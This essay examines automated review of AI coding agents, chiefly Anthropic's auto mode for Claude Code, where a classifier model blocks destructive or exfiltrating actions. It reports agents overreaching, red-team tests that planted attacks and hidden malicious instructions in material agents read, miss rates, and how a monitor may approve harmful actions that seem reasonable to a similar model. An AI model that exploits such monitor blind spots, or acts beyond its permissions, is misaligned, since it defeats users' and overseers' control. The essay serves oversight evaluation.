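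Wang and colleagues argue that people must remain part of the process because only they know what they want. A reviewing model can't tell from "Fix this bug" which files the user most wants to protect. An attacker who can trick the agent may also be able to trick the model that reviews it. These are serious objections to automated review. Wang and colleagues also argue that the absence of automated review from all 21 systems shows people are more reliable, but that argument is now much weaker. By August 2026 Anthropic was making automated review the default in Claude Code, and OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, offered it too.

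### Anthropic's move to automated review

Anthropic first offered automated review, which it calls auto mode, as an optional preview. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* described it as a safer alternative to turning off permission checks, but still recommended using it in isolated environments.

On 14 August 2026, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans. Large organisations and developers using Anthropic's platform had to opt in at first, though the company planned to change their default too. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on individual and team plans the following week.

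In Claude Code's auto mode, a model checks for actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. Actions it classifies as safe go ahead. If it blocks an action, the agent looks for another way to do the task or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to asking for approval.

Some limits apply even when the user has granted broad permission. For instance, the check ignores rules that would allow any Python program to run, and it is designed never to approve sending private code or passwords to an outside destination. A user who wants to send them has to leave auto mode or run the command herself.

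This design could reduce habituation, because the remaining prompts should be rarer and more likely to matter. Akhawe and Felt found that most people heeded browser warnings with those qualities. But Anthropic has not published how often users catch harmful actions in these prompts. A user who has seen no prompts for a week may also have lost track of what the agent is doing.

Anthropic also hired Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, to test the check. Apollo inserted artificial attacks into records of coding sessions. After Anthropic improved the check, the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. The check also improved on attacks that Apollo had kept secret from Anthropic. It caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught.

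A second test, by Trajectory Labs, provides little evidence about auto mode because almost all the attacks failed against the latest Claude models even without it. Trajectory Labs tried 72 attacks, ten times each, that hid malicious instructions in material the agent would read. None succeeded against these models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded with permission checks turned off. The results for Codex are better evidence that automated review can help. Attacks succeeded 19% of the time when Codex had full access and 5.8% when its own automatic review was on.

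### Should a company's AI decide what its AI may do?

In auto mode, one Anthropic model approves or blocks another's actions, and most users didn't ask for this. It raises separate worries about whether the check works, whose interests it serves and whether users agreed to it.

Anthropic can cite detection rates as evidence that the check works. It blocked 89% of the planted commands, while people blocked 13.6%. Agents work longer when they don't have to wait for approval, so they may attempt more harmful actions. But at those rates, an agent would have to attempt nearly eight times as many in auto mode before more got through than under manual approval.

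The advantage may be smaller in real work. The researchers chose clearly dangerous commands, but a well-trained agent will usually avoid a command it recognises as dangerous. The harmful actions it does attempt are more likely to seem reasonable to it, and a similar model may find them reasonable too. Anthropic's check missed a larger share of real overreach (17%) than of planted commands (11%), as we would expect, although the two tests used different cases.

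The company's incentives also matter, and detection rates don't measure them. A stricter check would stop more harm but would also interrupt more legitimate work, and Anthropic decides where to set the balance. Anthropic reports that business users who adopted auto mode submitted about 25% more pull requests. That may partly reflect which users chose to adopt it, but a company selling faster work has a reason not to block too much. It also has a reason to be careful, since it would lose customers after a widely reported disaster. Outside testing reduces the concern, but Anthropic commissioned these tests and published the results.

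The way Anthropic introduced the default is weak evidence that users consented to it. Some users who had already chosen another default would be asked whether they wanted to switch. Those who had never chosen would see a notice and start in auto mode. The people who had given the matter least thought were therefore the least likely to be asked. They can switch back with a keyboard shortcut, but if few do, the reason could just as easily be inertia as approval.

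Users didn't choose the old default of permission prompts either, and many wrote rules to avoid them. Some default is unavoidable, and auto mode is probably safer for someone who approves everything unread. Someone who reads every request carefully may lose real protection under auto mode, so she has the most reason to change the setting.

Companies could make automated review easier to trust by letting customers use a check from another developer, which might not share the agent's blind spots. Independent testers could also plant harmful actions throughout the year and publish how many got through. The law could make companies pay for damage that their checks should have prevented, which would give them a financial reason to set the checks strictly, even for users who never open the settings.
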